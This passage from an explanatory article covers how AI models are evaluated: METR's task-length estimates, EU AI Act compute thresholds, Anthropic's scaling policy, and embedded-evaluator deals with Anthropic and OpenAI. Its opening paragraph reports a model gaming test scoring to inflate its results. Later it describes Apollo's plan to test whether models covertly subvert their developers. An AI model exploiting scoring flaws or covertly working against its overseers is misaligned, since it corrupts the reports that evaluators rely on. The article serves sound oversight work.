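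Pushing harder for a high score can also produce a false one. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When people checked the successful attempts, they found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator therefore has to read what the model did as well as count its successes, which is slow when an attempt runs to millions of tokens.

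Even a careful test covers only some of the situations in which a model will be used. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The notes in an agent's memory can halve its refusals without any change to its weights, so a test run before release, when the notes are empty, may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves a few months later.

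### Rules that count training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has duties such as documenting the model and, for the most capable models, testing for systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't know or estimate the original's training compute, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

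The retailer would be nowhere near this. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, and running a model takes about two. For a model with 100 billion weights, three passes through the original 200 cases would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 60,000 = 3.6 × 10¹⁶

operations. A third of 10²⁵ is about 90 million times as much.

Prompting uses far more compute, but none of it is training. Without caching, putting the 20,000 tokens of examples in front of 100,000 complaints takes

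2 × 10¹¹ × 20,000 × 100,000 = 4 × 10²⁰

operations, about 11,000 times as many as fine-tuning. On a plain reading of the guidelines, this doesn't count at all, because the retailer has left the model as it was. A prompt could raise a model's score on a dangerous task a great deal and still not make its writer a provider. Prompting could count indirectly if a company used a prompted model to write training data, since the AI Act treats the generation of synthetic data as part of training. The company would need an enormous amount of it.

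The compute test also misses nearly all fine-tuning. The model that praised dictators did so after training on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. So in practice the guidelines mostly separate companies that retrain a model on a huge scale from everyone else, and don't favour prompting over fine-tuning. This is reasonable, because a shop that tunes a model on 200 complaints can't be expected to test it for biological risks. The original provider keeps its duty to assess a model with systemic risk, and it is better placed to notice when new tools have made the model more capable. Other parts of the AI Act depend on how a company uses an AI system, whether it adapted the system by prompting or by training.

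A rule that requires new tests after a certain amount of training won't be triggered by a better harness. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, addressed this by requiring a new assessment either after a large increase in effective compute or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. It has since rewritten the policy.

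Anthropic has proposed a similar approach for legislation. According to The Decoder, its framework would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. A capability threshold could count gains from prompts and tools, but it relies on tests that bring the capability out. A compute threshold is easier to apply in one respect, because a company can calculate a model's compute without knowing anything about prompts.

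A report every six months would capture gains from better prompts and tools, even without any new training. But it could come months late, since a new harness can spread among users in days. A developer could shorten the delay by keeping a fixed set of dangerous tasks and rerunning them whenever it releases a new tool or an outside team reports a much higher score.

### What embedded evaluators can see

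In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This access would let them check safety practices, report incidents and assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Evaluators with this access could see the best prompts and harnesses that a company's own staff use, instead of rediscovering them through an API.

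Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of the AI evaluator METR company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the details of model architecture. Anthropic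 can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' findings. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

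OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
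| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is much more access than an API offers, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four firms seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation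 with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR wrote in October that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have roughly the access an employee has to code and infrastructure, including training code. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's terms. The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also recalls that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. Even full access might not have been enough in that time, because they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

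OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards rather than maximum capability, but they still depend on elicitation. One claim Apollo will assess is that strong evaluations fail to elicit any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. If Apollo finds no such attempt, it will face the same uncertainty as an evaluator with a low score on a hacking test. Fine-tuning would make the result more convincing, at least if Apollo can find suitable training examples. The terms that thezvi quotes promise Apollo the tools and computing power for independent testing, and let METR run elicitation experiments on checkpoints from its assigned training run, but they don't mention fine-tuning.
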